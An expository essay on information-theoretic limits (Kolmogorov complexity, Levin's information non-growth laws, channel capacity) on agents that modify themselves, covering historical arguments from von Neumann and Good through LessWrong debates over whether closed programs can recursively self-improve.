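# Information-theoretic bounds on the self-modification of agents

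## Self-modification and the measures of information

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own program, parameters, memory or hardware, including building a replacement. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied it since the 1940s, mostly because a machine that makes itself more capable might use the added capability to improve itself further. Information theory is relevant because its theorems limit what processing can achieve. A program that runs without input can add almost nothing to its own information content, no computation can create information about the world that was missing from its data, and a noisy channel can carry information reliably only at a limited rate. Whether these theorems restrict an actual agent, or only one way of modelling it, depends on easily overlooked details, such as what "information" means in each theorem.

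The simplest case is a program that edits its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own source code, tests the changed versions on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of them. A neural network can also learn from its own output. In a method called STaR, a language model writes out reasoning for a set of problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. An AI system can also design and train the model that will replace it, which Chen and colleagues place at the far end of a scale of autonomy. Even at Anthropic, an AI company where the model Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the merged code as of May 2026, choosing which research problems matter remains the bottleneck. The successor is the agent that exists after any of these changes,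 whether a patched copy of the old one or a separate machine.

Self-modification does not have to improve an agent. Some computer viruses rewrite their own text to escape detection, and Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that such rewriting leaves the underlying algorithm unchanged. Calling a successor better requires a measure of capability, which here means performance on a stated family of tasks within stated limits of time and memory. It also requires a procedure to do the measuring. The useful kind is a verifier, which judges a proposed answer or successor by a criterion the proposer does not set.

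### Where the worry came from

Organisms reproduce without loss of complexity and have grown more elaborate over evolution, yet there is a plausible argument that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. The builder must contain a full description of the product, plus the machinery to read that description and act on it, so it seems that the builder must be the more complicated of the two. The mathematician John von Neumann described this conflict in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. In lectures of December 1949, printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he tried to resolve it by arguing that there is a critical size. Below it, each automaton can only make a simpler one, while above it automata can make others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical size is in the millions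 of parts, if one starts from a dozen or two kinds of simple part. He also admitted that all this would stay vague until someone defined "complication" properly. He used that word to mean what an object can do, but he stated the threshold as a count of parts, and an object with more parts can't necessarily do more.

In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the optimistic argument, which Yampolskiy quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examined the opposite view, a dictum in AI research that it is a mistake, called the "bootstrap fallacy", to think a machine could improve itself without limit. The main support for this view was that decades of learning programs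 had stalled at a low level, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which worked well at first and then stopped making progress. A more theoretical argument was that a learner is fast only if it strongly favours some hypotheses over others, and that this bias limits what it can ever learn.

Hall disagreed. Individual scientists are limited by memory and lifespan, but he saw no limit to what the scientific community can learn, and a human-level machine could emulate a community. This is a fair reply to a generalisation from failed programs, but it is weak evidence about closed systems, because scientists get new information from outside by running experiments. A closed system receives no input and no random bits after it starts. The information-theoretic bounds are strictest for such systems, so the dispute needs more precise terms than either side had.

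### Information in a single object

This section uses terms from two theories of information. Claude Shannon's, from 1948, concerns messages drawn from a random source. The other, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, concerns individual objects and does not use probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) compare the two theories concept by concept in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*.

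The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts, on a fixed universal machine (one that can imitate every other machine). For example, a program that outputs a string of a million zeros needs only the instruction "print n zeros" and the number n. In a standard code that marks its own end, writing n takes about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, with logarithms to base two, or about 30 bits when n is a million. K(x) is therefore at most about 30 bits plus the length of the instruction, although the string is a million bits long.

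The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly cannot be generated by a program much shorter than the results themselves, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Of all strings of length n, at most a fraction 2^(m−n) have complexity m or less, so no more than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by 10 bits or more.

The choice of universal machine matters, but only up to an additive constant. Grünwald and Vitányi show this with two programming languages. If someone has written a Java-to-LISP compiler in LISP, then any Java program for x becomes a LISP program for x with the compiler attached, and

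K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + 2 × (length of the compiler).

The same holds in the other direction. If each compiler takes 100,000 bits, the two measures differ by at most 200,000 bits on any string. That bound is far larger than the 30 bits given for the million zeros, so the figure of 30 bits is not meaningful. For a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, the bound is about a thousandth of one per cent of the raw size. Statements about K are informative when the quantities in them are large compared with the constant.

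No program computes K(x) for every x. Running more candidate programs can reveal shorter descriptions of x and so lower the upper bound on K(x), but there is no general way to confirm that a description is the shortest.

### Information from a source, and about something else

Entropy is Shannon's measure of the uncertainty in a random source. If outcome x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x).

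A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits per toss, so a thousand tosses compress to about 470 bits on average.

Entropy is defined for a source and K for an individual outcome, and they can differ greatly. If a fair coin decides which of two novels to send, the entropy is 1 bit, though each novel may have a complexity of millions of bits. Grünwald and Vitányi give a theorem that relates the two quantities. For a computable source, the average of K over the outcomes is at least the entropy, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the probability distribution plus a constant. In the example, the distribution's complexity accounts for the millions of extra bits, because a description of the distribution has to include both novels.

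Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits that knowing Y removes from the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of it that is wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so Y carries 0.53 bits about X. This quantity, the mutual information, is an average over possible observations, and in other cases a single observation can leave the observer less certain than before.

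If someone passes the report on, again with one error in ten, the final version Z is wrong 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits about the coin. This illustrates the data-processing inequality: if Z comes from Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Relabelling Y reversibly loses no information about X, merging or blurring its values can lose some, and no processing of Y, random or not, can add any. The inequality does not apply if the person passing on the report also looks at the coin, because Z then no longer comes from Y alone.

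Kolmogorov's theory has a counterpart for individual objects. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is defined like K(x), except that the program also receives y as input. The information in y about x is, up to a small correction, K(x) − K(x|y), the number of bits that y saves in describing x. Leonid Levin proved a similar law for this quantity, called information non-growth. Under this law, computable processing, even with random bits, cannot systematically add algorithmic information about a given object.

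The last measure, channel capacity, applies to the channel between an agent and its surroundings. It is the most information the channel can carry per use, which is the maximum of I(X;Y) over all probability distributions of the input X. A channel that flips one bit in ten has a capacity of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per use. A sender reaches this capacity by using zeros and ones equally often, but gets only 0.21 bits per use by sending zeros nine times in ten. At capacity, sending a million bits reliably takes about 1.9 million uses.

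### A program's text and its behaviour

For an agent that rewrites itself, "the complexity of the program" can mean the complexity of what the program does or K(p), the complexity of its text p, including comments, unused routines and variable names. Grünwald and Vitányi define K(f), for a function f from inputs to outputs, as the smallest complexity of any program that computes f. If p computes f, K(f) is never larger than K(p), and it can be far smaller.

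Appending a million random bits to a program as a comment raises K(p) by about a million but leaves K(f) unchanged, because the comment never runs. The description of a neural network can also grow without changing what the network computes. If a layer's 1,000 hidden units are listed in a simple order, such as by the size of their first weight, shuffling them at random with their connections attached keeps the outputs the same up to rounding. The new list of parameters takes about 8,500 more bits to describe, because that many bits are needed to specify one of the 1,000! possible orderings.

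A program can also make real gains without changing K(f). Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler that people run on its own source code. It might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the next, until further passes change nothing. K(f) stays constant because the compiler still turns the same inputs into the same outputs, but its capability under a time limit increases.

K(f) is also harder to determine than K(x). One can confirm that a short program outputs a given string by running it, but confirming from examples that it computes a given function would require comparing the two on infinitely many inputs.

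### Four questions to ask of a bound

A theorem from this family may be correct and still allow an agent to improve. Four questions help identify such cases.

1. Which quantity does it limit? Text complexity, behavioural complexity, information about the world and bits per second are all "information", and a cap on one puts no automatic cap on the others. Von Neumann's threshold suffered from just this slide, between what an automaton can do and how many parts it has.

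2. What counts as inside the system? *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* describes a constructor that builds automata larger and more complex than itself. There is no paradox, since the constructor works from an instruction, and the complexity of the product is already in the instruction. Count the instruction as part of the parent and the total has not grown; leave it out and the parent has received input. Current AI systems raise the same issue. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% of 45 self-improving systems close their loop against a machine-checkable target such as a test suite or an answer key, and the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. A bound on "the agent" has a different meaning depending on which side of the line the tests and that procedure fall.

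3. How much time and memory does it assume? The definition of K has no clock in it, so a shortest program counts even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Hall deliberately kept speed apart from the question of limits on learning, though he reckoned that ten years of Moore's law would make a human-level AI a thousand times faster, enough to read an average book in a second. On a definition of capability that includes a time limit, that would be an enormous gain.

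4. What connects the quantity to capability? This usually takes a separate argument, for instance a proof that no program below a certain complexity can do the task at all. The million random bits in the comment show why one cannot take the link for granted: they raise K(p) by more than most useful edits would, and the program performs no task any better.

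## How much information a closed program can add to itself

Anyone who knows the full starting state of a closed system and the rule it runs by can reproduce everything it will ever do. The starting state and the number of steps are therefore enough to describe any later state, however often the system has rewritten itself. The number of steps takes few bits to write down, so the system's Kolmogorov complexity can hardly grow.

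### The derivation

Let s_0 be the state at the start: the program, its memory and anything else that can change. Let s_t be the state after t steps. One program that outputs s_t works as follows:

1. It runs the shortest program for s_0, which produces the starting state.
2. It runs the shortest program for t, which produces the number of steps.
3. It applies the system's update rule t times to the starting state, outputs the result and halts.

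The two inner programs take K(s_0) and K(t) bits. Each marks its own end, so they need no separator. The remaining instructions, including the update rule, take some number of bits c that is the same for every starting state and every t. The shortest program for s_t is at most as long as this one, so

K(s_t) ≤ K(s_0) + K(t) + c.

The derivation does not depend on which part of the state is program and which is data, so the same bound applies to a program that rewrites itself as to one that only writes to a file. However, the system must not be able to change the update rule. For an agent that edits only its software, the rule is the processor's instruction set. If the agent can also rebuild its processor, the processor is part of the state, and the rule must describe whatever remains fixed, which is ultimately the laws of physics.

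Writing the number of steps t takes at most about log t + 2 log log t bits. A machine running a billion steps per second reaches t = 10^18 after about 32 years. At that point log t is 59.8 and 2 log log t is 11.8, so the gain is at most about 72 bits plus the constant. Running a thousand times longer would allow about ten more bits.

These 72 bits are an upper limit for all times up to 10^18, and at many of those times the actual limit is lower. After exactly 10^18 steps it is close to zero, because "10^18" is a short description of the step count. If a program halts, describing its output requires no step count, since one can run the program until it stops. If the successor is the output of such a program, its complexity is at most K(s_0) + c.

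In *Is there a model for RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), a message to the SL4 mailing list, the data-compression specialist Matt Mahoney (2008) roughly estimated the genetic information behind a human brain at 10^7 bits and the knowledge a brain can learn at 10^9 bits. If both figures are right and the knowledge does not compress, about 99% of it has to come from outside the genome, through the senses or by chance, so a brain growing up as a closed system could never hold it.

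### Small gains do happen

People often state the bound too strongly. Mahoney's message states that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* likewise states that no closed system without true randomness can increase in Kolmogorov complexity. Both claims are slightly wrong. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on the mailing list a week after Mahoney's message, and Thomas McCabe (2008) quoted it in his reply.

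De Blanc's machine builds a copy of itself, except that the model number in the copy's memory is one higher. It has infinitely many descendants, all different. Only finitely many machines are at most as complex as machine 1, so some descendants must be more complex. If machine N is the first of these, its parent, machine N − 1, is at most as complex as machine 1 and has therefore built something more complex than itself.

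This fits the derived bound, because one can describe machine N by giving machine 1 and the number N. The line of copies nearly reaches the bound. Anyone with a copy can read off both the original design and the model number, and most numbers up to 10^18 take about 60 bits or more to describe. A typical machine around generation 10^18 is therefore about 60 bits more complex than the first, give or take a constant. McCabe accepted the counterexample and correctly stated that, for a single step, the complexity of an output is at most that of the function plus that of the input, plus a small constant.

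One of Yudkowsky's examples shows when the stronger claim is right. A program simulates an evolutionary tournament among 10^44 organisms and prints the winner after a preset number of generations. (10^44 is one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth.) The program already contains the stopping point and the scoring rule, so the winner's complexity can exceed the program's by at most a constant. If someone instead stopped the simulation at an arbitrary organism and printed it, its serial number could add up to about 161 bits.

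### A sequence of self-improving programs

Later in 2008 Mahoney drafted a paper formally defining recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* sets out the definitions. A goal is a function G that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score never falls, and keeps rising, as its time limit increases. Program Q improves on program P if both have the goal and Q, roughly speaking, scores higher in the same time. A recursively self-improving program is the first in an infinite sequence P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, where each program improves on the one before and outputs the next when given the input −1.

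Mahoney finds that K(P_n) is O(log n), meaning that for large n it is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Yampolskiy concludes that the program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The result follows from the same argument as before. To describe P_n, give P_1 and n, with the instruction to feed in −1 and repeat n − 1 times:

K(P_n) ≤ K(P_1) + K(n) + c.

For the millionth program, the gain is at most about 29 bits plus the constant. Bounding each generation separately would give a much looser limit, because each program can exceed its predecessor in information content by a constant, and a million such constants add up to millions of bits. Describing the whole chain at once shows that most of those gains cannot happen.

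The short form "K(P_n) is O(log n)" omits K(P_1). This is formally correct for a fixed sequence, because K(P_1) stays constant as n grows and O notation absorbs constants, but it is easy to misread. If P_1 has a complexity of a billion bits, the millionth program may also have a complexity of about a billion bits, even though log n is only about 20. The logarithm would reach K(P_1) only at generation 2^1,000,000,000. For any feasible number of generations, log n limits the gain in complexity but gives almost no information about the total.

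Yampolskiy's conclusion holds if "knowledge" means bits of Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't follow if the word has its ordinary sense, since a closed program can compute and store the first billion primes, even though that table has a very short description. Right after Mahoney's result, he mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might get only logarithmic returns from reinvesting its intelligence. Those returns are gains in ability, whereas Mahoney's bound concerns the length of a description, although the formulas look alike.

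In a September 2008 message, which Denis (2008), another member of the list, quoted in a reply, Mahoney explained that the theorem covers only self-improvement that uses no external information unavailable at the start. This excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. He also conceded that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program that would do better with more time.

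### A part can be more complex than the whole

The bound applies to the complete state, but a successor is usually only one part of that state, such as a file in memory. A part can be more complex than the whole.

A short program can list every string of 1,000 bits in order. The list's complexity is at most a constant plus about 17 bits to encode the number 1,000. Yet almost every string on the list has a complexity of nearly 1,000 bits or more. To print just one of them, a program must also specify which one, and a string's position in the list is a number as long as the string itself.

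Yudkowsky applies this to cosmology. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, so does the entire universe and its history. The Earth alone would be far more complex, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where to find it. Schmidhuber (1997) similarly observed in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* that computing all computable universes may take much less information than computing only ours.

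In principle, a closed agent can produce a successor far more complex than itself. An agent with a complexity of 500 bits could write out every 1,000-bit program, and most of these would be more complex than the agent. But the list would take up about 10^304 bits of memory, more than any physical computer could hold. An unbroken block of memory takes many bits to locate only if the memory is enormous. If the successor is one such block in a memory of at most 10^18 bits, describing it takes the starting state plus at most about 72 bits each for the block's position, its length and the time at which it appears. The successor can therefore be at most about 216 bits more complex than the starting state, plus a constant.

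A successor made of arbitrary pieces scattered over the memory could take more bits to describe, but something has to select the pieces. If a rule in the agent's own program selects them, the selection adds only a constant number of bits. A selection made by a person is an input, so the system is no longer closed. For example, a person who chooses one of 1,024 candidate successors adds up to about ten bits.

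### Adding random bits

A closed system has no random bits by definition, but many real agents use them. Language models, for example, usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution. The later state of such an agent depends on s_0, t and the random bits it has drawn. Very few strings of random bits can be compressed, so an agent that stores its random bits gains almost one bit of complexity for each bit stored.

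A generator that supplies a billion bits per second adds information much faster than running time can. It delivers 72 bits in less than a tenth of a microsecond, while the step counter takes 32 years to add as much.

However, the extra complexity need not be useful, and changes with no purpose raise Kolmogorov complexity fastest. Yudkowsky points out that a few million random changes to the simulated organisms would greatly increase the system's complexity, while changes made to meet some compact criterion of goodness would not, because the criterion would serve as a short description of them.

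### Information about a fixed target

What one usually wants from a self-modification is information about something in particular, such as a password, a disease or the layout of a building. Let y be a complete description of the target, and x the state of the agent. The information that x contains about y is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

the number of bits one saves by describing the two together instead of separately. This differs from the simpler expression K(y) − K(y|x) by at most an amount of the order of the logarithm of the complexities, according to *Forbidden Information*, a later paper of Levin's. The correction sounds negligible, but Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, warned that errors of this size can exceed the mutual information itself.

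Levin first announced the non-growth laws in 1974, without proofs. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, restates them for finite strings, in bits. The first law is about deterministic processing. For every algorithm A there is a constant c_A such that

I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c_A

for all x and y, provided that A halts on x. The idea is that if A(x) helps to describe y, then x helps about as much, because the description can begin by running A on x. Levin's own comparison was that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime".

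The second law covers randomness. Suppose the agent in state x draws a string z from a probability distribution P_x, which some algorithm can compute from x. Then for all x and y

E 2^I(⟨x,z⟩:y) ≤ 2^(I(x:y) + c),

where E is the average over the draws z, ⟨x,z⟩ is the pair of x and z, and c depends only on the algorithm that computes P_x.

Let g = I(⟨x,z⟩:y) − I(x:y) − c be the gain in information beyond the constant c. By the second law, the average of 2^g is at most 1. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 can be 2^m or more in at most a fraction 2^(−m) of cases, so the probability of gaining m bits or more beyond the constant is at most 2^(−m). This bound is one in 1,024 for ten bits and about one in 10^30 for 100 bits. *Algorithmic Statistics* and Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) also conclude that randomised computation can increase information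 only with negligible probability.

The proof is short if one uses the simpler expression K(y) − K(y|x), and it rests on the same step as Vereshchagin's proof for infinite sequences. For each z, the numbers 2^(−K(y|x,z)) behave like probabilities, because they add up to at most 1 over all y. Their average over z is another set of such numbers, which depends only on x and which a program can approximate from below, since P_x is computable. A basic theorem about Kolmogorov complexity is that 2^(−K(y|x)) is the largest set of numbers of this kind, up to a constant factor C. So

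E 2^(−K(y|x,z)) ≤ C × 2^(−K(y|x)).

Dividing by 2^(−K(y|x)) gives E 2^(K(y|x) − K(y|x,z)) ≤ C, where the exponent is the number of bits by which z shortens the description of y. If random draws of z reliably helped to describe y, averaging over all possible draws would give the same help from x alone.

Guessing comes close to the limit. If y is a random 1,000-bit key, an agent that writes down 20 random bits will match the first 20 bits of the key about once in a million attempts. If it instead writes down all 2^20 possible beginnings, one must be right, but the agent still needs 20 bits to identify it, as with the list of strings. A lock that responds to correct guesses could supply those bits, but its response would be an input.

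But if the agent can check the answer without help, for example because it holds a puzzle whose only solution is y, it could find y by trying every string in order, with no randomness. In Levin's sense, x then already contains all the information about y, up to a constant, though the search may take far too long to be practical.

Levin also considered targets that no search can reach, such as the set of all true statements of arithmetic shorter than 10^10 symbols. He postulated that the information this set shares with the library of all mathematical publications is less than the combined length of a definition of the set and a reference to the library. The non-growth laws support this, because neither computation nor chance can be expected to add more. But it remains a postulate because it concerns what physical processes, including the people who write the publications, can produce.

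### The conditions

Levin's laws have several conditions that matter for an agent that rewrites itself.

- The processing has to halt. Vereshchagin describes a process that starts from a number n, runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, and adds each result to a list when a program halts. Eventually the list is complete, and its complexity is at least n minus a constant. For n equal to a million, this is nearly a million bits from a starting point of about 29. But the process never halts, and no general method can tell when the list is complete. The closed-system bound still holds at each definite time t, so the time of completion must itself take nearly n bits to describe. That puts it at roughly 2^n steps at the very least.

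- The constant c_A depends on the algorithm. A program with the key written into its code can turn any input into the key, and its constant is then about as large as the key's complexity. So if a separate program does the rewriting, one has to count that program as part of x, or the first law restricts very little.

- An algorithm has to be able to compute the random distribution from x. Imagine a coin whose probability of heads, written in binary, spells out the key. By tossing it often enough, the agent could read off the key, at a cost of roughly 4^k tosses for the first k digits. Such a coin is really a measuring instrument. The same goes for any "noise" that depends on the target.

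- The target has to be fixed before the draw. Afterwards, z of course contains full information about z. With many targets, the chances add up: if 2^40 different targets would all be of interest, the probability of gaining m bits about at least one of them can be as high as 2^(40−m).

McCabe thought the issue moot because the input to any real device has huge complexity. He is right about robots and programs with internet access, but this is less obvious for an agent in a sandbox, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. If we count its coding benchmarks and any language model it calls as part of the starting state, only random sampling comes from outside. The agent's archive can then hold hardly more information about, say, a company's private code than the starting state did, except by a very unlikely accident. But that starting state would be billions of bits long, and none of these bounds limits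 how much better a successor could use it.

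## The argument that self-improvement is impossible because complexity cannot grow

If a closed program cannot add to its own complexity, and a better program must be more complex, then a closed program cannot improve itself. The Twitter user atroyn used an argument of this kind against recursive self-improvement in general. DaemonicSigil (2023) quoted most of it and replied in *Contra Anton 🏴‍☠️ on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

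atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly from the information available. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world's complexity, so, atroyn reasons, it must itself be more complex. A program p1 that improves itself would therefore have to emit a program p2 more complex than p1, which is impossible.

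Two repairs make the argument stronger. A program can produce something slightly more complex than itself, so the argument has to assume that improvement takes more than this slight excess. The bound also covers only programs that receive no input, so the conclusion has to be about those. The repaired argument is as follows:

1. An agent's capability is how well it predicts the world from the information it has.
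2. A closed program cannot produce a successor that is more complex than itself by more than a small number of bits, c.
3. A program that predicts better is more complex than one that predicts worse, by more than c bits.
4. An agent improves itself only if it produces a successor that predicts better.
5. Therefore, no closed program can improve itself.

The definition of capability ignores speed, so a successor that makes the same predictions a thousand times faster doesn't count as an improvement, although most people would call it one.

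The bound on successors is correct, and it applies to behaviour as well as to text. If p outputs q, then the program "run p, then run whatever p outputs" behaves exactly as q does. This program is longer than p by a fixed number of instructions, so the complexity of q's behaviour exceeds that of p by at most a constant. The argument's remaining premise is that a better predictor must be more complex.

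### Whether a better predictor has to be more complex

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a page of notes, rejects Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of useful complexity because it is highest for completely random objects.

A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post gave a more concrete example. Program p1 stores 100 points on the path of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Program p2 computes a parabola from the ball's initial position, its initial velocity and the Moon's gravity. In two dimensions, p2 needs five numbers, or 160 bits at 32 bits each, while p1 needs 200 numbers, or 6,400 bits, for points at equal time intervals. If the points are a tenth of a second apart, p1's straight lines miss the true path by up to 2 millimetres, and p2 has no such error.

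The comparison is fair to p1 only if the stored points contain measurement errors. If the 100 points lie exactly on the parabola, a short program can compute the whole table from the same five numbers, so the table's complexity is little more than 160 bits. But if the last 8 bits of each number are noise, the table contains about 1,600 incompressible bits, which make p1 both more complex and less accurate.

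A closed p1 could make the change itself. If its code includes a standard fitting routine, it can fit a parabola to its 100 points, which averages out much of the noise, and then discard the table. This improves its predictions and lowers its complexity.

The same commenter also imagined two objects, A and B, that are about to collide. Program p1 has data on every atom of A but none on B, while p2 has only the mass, position and velocity of each. Again p2 is simpler and better, but a closed p1 could not build it, because p1 contains no information about B, and Levin's laws show that neither computation nor chance can be expected to supply it. The example therefore refutes the premise about complexity, but it does not support the idea that a closed program can always improve.

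DaemonicSigil makes the general point with Bayesian reasoning, in which a reasoner starts with a probability for every hypothesis (a prior) and updates these probabilities on the evidence. A short program can specify an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Its prior could be the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to data that shorter programs can generate, though any real program would have to approximate it. A worse reasoner can be almost arbitrarily complex, because the exact pattern of its mistakes takes information to describe. For example, if a reasoner differs from a good one on a random tenth of a million yes-or-no questions, listing those differences takes about 470,000 bits.

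A more extreme case is a program that searches all other programs for the best scorer. It runs every program of up to L bits for at most t steps on a test T, and outputs the one with the highest score. The search program consists of the test, the two numbers and some fixed instructions, so

K(winner) ≤ K(T) + K(L) + K(t) + a constant.

If L = 10^9 and t = 10^18, specifying L and t takes at most about 112 bits. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, one participant guessed that a search program for a superintelligence would fit into a megabyte. If that is right, the highest scorer among all programs up to a billion bits long has a complexity of at most about 8 million bits.

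Nobody could run this search, because there are about 2^1,000,000,000 programs to try, but it still refutes the premise. The searcher has no useful predictor until the search ends, when it gets the best one in that range while its complexity grows by no more than the constant.

The result depends heavily on the test, however. The test can pose questions without containing their answers, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, as with the prime factors of a large number. But a prediction about the next ten seconds can only be checked by waiting to see what happens, and the observation is then an input. A closed searcher, which takes no input, would have to use simulated worlds instead. The test must then include an assumption about which worlds are likely, and the winning program will predict the real world well only if that assumption is roughly right. The test must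 also specify any goal the program is meant to have. If describing what people value takes a billion bits, a search for a program that respects those values cannot fit into a megabyte.

### When the first program is already the shortest

atroyn does give a reason for the premise. If a simpler program predicted the world as well as p1, then p1's complexity would not be the minimum for intelligence at that level, which it was supposed to be. This confuses two minimums. The complexity of p1 is the length of the shortest program that makes p1's particular predictions, including its mistakes. The shortest program that predicts *as well as* p1 may make quite different mistakes and be much shorter.

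Some commenters thought atroyn was assuming that the two minimums coincide, so that p1 is already the shortest program with its level of performance. Under that assumption the premise nearly holds. Any program with a smaller prediction error than p1 performs at least as well, so it cannot be simpler, though it could be equally complex. Every better program is strictly more complex only if p1 is the best of all programs up to its own complexity.

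It helps to write B(k) for the best performance of any program with a complexity of at most k. If a closed agent has complexity k1, its successor has a complexity of at most k1 + c, so the successor's performance is at most

B(k1 + c).

This theorem is correct and does not need the premise that better predictors are always more complex. But it only limits how much the agent can improve; it does not rule improvement out. To reach atroyn's conclusion, one must also assume that the agent already performs at B(k1) and that the next c bits of complexity would allow nothing better.

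A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post replied that most programs are not at this limit, and that the first self-improving AI, which people would write, is unlikely to be an exception. Its successor might not be at the limit either. This seems right, since a single patternless mistake lowers a program's score and adds to its complexity. It would also be very hard to show that a large program had reached the limit, because that would mean proving that no simpler program performs better. atroyn mentions that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable but treats this as unimportant, although it matters a good deal for this reading of the argument.

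Another commenter doubted that the assumption would rule out self-improvement even if it were true. The shortest program with a given performance might go through what looks like self-improvement before making its prediction. The searcher could be such a program, since it is short for what it achieves because it spends its time testing candidates and then uses the best one. If performance is defined only by the final prediction, however long that takes, the searcher counts as having the best candidate's ability from the start.

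An earlier version of the argument builds the limit in from the beginning. It comes from a 2016 post by the LessWrong user contravariant, which the forum's index page *Kolmogorov Complexity* lists. Let S be the source code of an intelligence strictly better than every intelligence with a complexity below K. A machine smaller than K can rewrite itself as often as it likes without ever producing S. It could print S somewhere in a list of all possible strings, but it could not pick S out of the list. (Strictly, the machine has to be smaller than K by more than a constant.)

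The post then lists three logical possibilities: S might not exist once K is large enough, the machine might get the missing bits from outside, or it might stay below S permanently.

One commenter thought that, for practical purposes, S does not exist. This would be true if there is an algorithm for thinking that no other can beat, however much hardware one adds, and if that algorithm is not too many orders of magnitude longer than everything humanity has written. Extra hardware hardly affects the comparison, because describing a computer with a thousand times more memory takes only about ten more bits. Another commenter objected that there is no best machine if intelligence means the range of problems a machine can solve. Theorems support this objection for some families of problems.

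If S exists, a closed machine will never produce it. How much this matters depends on how far below K the machine starts and how good the intelligences below K are. The argument includes no estimate of either.

### Yudkowsky's non sequitur and the 400-bit civilisation

Yudkowsky had discussed the same family of arguments in 2008, in *Complexity and Intelligence*. The version he considers has a milder conclusion, that an AI needs a high-bandwidth stream of sensory data to grow up because it can gain complexity in no other way. He thinks this rests on a bad inference. The inference starts from the premise that a machine that can solve all problems up to complexity N must itself have a complexity of about N, and concludes that a machine that becomes more complex will be able to solve more problems. He calls this "formally a non-sequitur". The premise implies that complexity is necessary for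 solving those problems, but not that it is sufficient.

This is a good reply to the idea that sensory data helps simply by adding bits, but it is less effective against the argument that a program's complexity limits what it can solve. If solving all problems up to N takes a complexity of about N, a closed program of complexity k stops improving near k, whether or not extra bits would have helped it. To show that the program can improve, one still has to show that it starts well below that limit.

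Yudkowsky also argues that a closed system can learn mathematics. With unlimited memory, it could write out every sensory experience it might have, up to some length, together with its own reaction to each. So in principle it could find, without observing anything, every proof that observation could give it. Observation is still useful for finding out where in the universe the system is, which computation alone cannot determine. Writing out every experience is impractical, because there are 2^1,000 possible experiences of just 1,000 bits.

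His main example is a program of 400 bits that simulates an enormous universe. Life evolves on one of its planets, becomes intelligent and invents science and computers. Over trillions of years or more, its descendants spread between galaxies and exchange what they learn. The program then flashes a message across the simulated sky, with a problem to solve, instructions for replying and a threat to destroy the universe if the answer is wrong.

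This civilisation and everything it has ever learned have a Kolmogorov complexity of 400 bits. The brain of the person who wrote the program is far more complex, because singling out one particular brain takes far more than 400 bits. Yet the civilisation would presumably be much better at solving the problem.

Yudkowsky traces the civilisation's mathematical ability back through its history and argues that it never had to come from outside the simulation. Later minds learned by methods that earlier minds had devised or approved. The first minds got their methods from natural selection, which follows the rule "keep what works" and which resulted from the simulated physics.

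Nobody knows whether a 400-bit program could produce such a universe, and no physical computer could simulate one that large. But a counterexample only needs to be possible. A more serious complication is that the 400 bits describe the whole simulation, and a single mind inside it could be enormously complex, just as one string can be more complex than the list it appears in. The example therefore works best if the whole civilisation counts as the agent, as Yudkowsky presents it.

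Yudkowsky rejects the possible reply that the 400-bit program was as intelligent as the civilisation all along because it produced the civilisation. He compares this to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". In his view, a planetary ecology is more impressive than the strand of RNA it grew from, even if it was implicit in the strand, because it can do more in a given time. atroyn's argument seems to depend on the reasoning that Yudkowsky mocks. One LessWrong commenter observed that, without the word "complexity", the argument amounts to the claim that a machine can only build machines it could have simulated anyway.

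Yudkowsky accepts that, if the known laws of physics are true, a self-improving mind without senses should not be able to surpass a civilisation of this kind in mathematics. He adds that such a mind might stop improving much sooner if it ran on a laptop.

### Whether the argument would also rule out evolution and learning

Several people on LessWrong suspected that atroyn's argument proves too much. If no program can lead to a better one, it is hard to see how children become better at predicting the world, or how evolution turned simple organisms into people.

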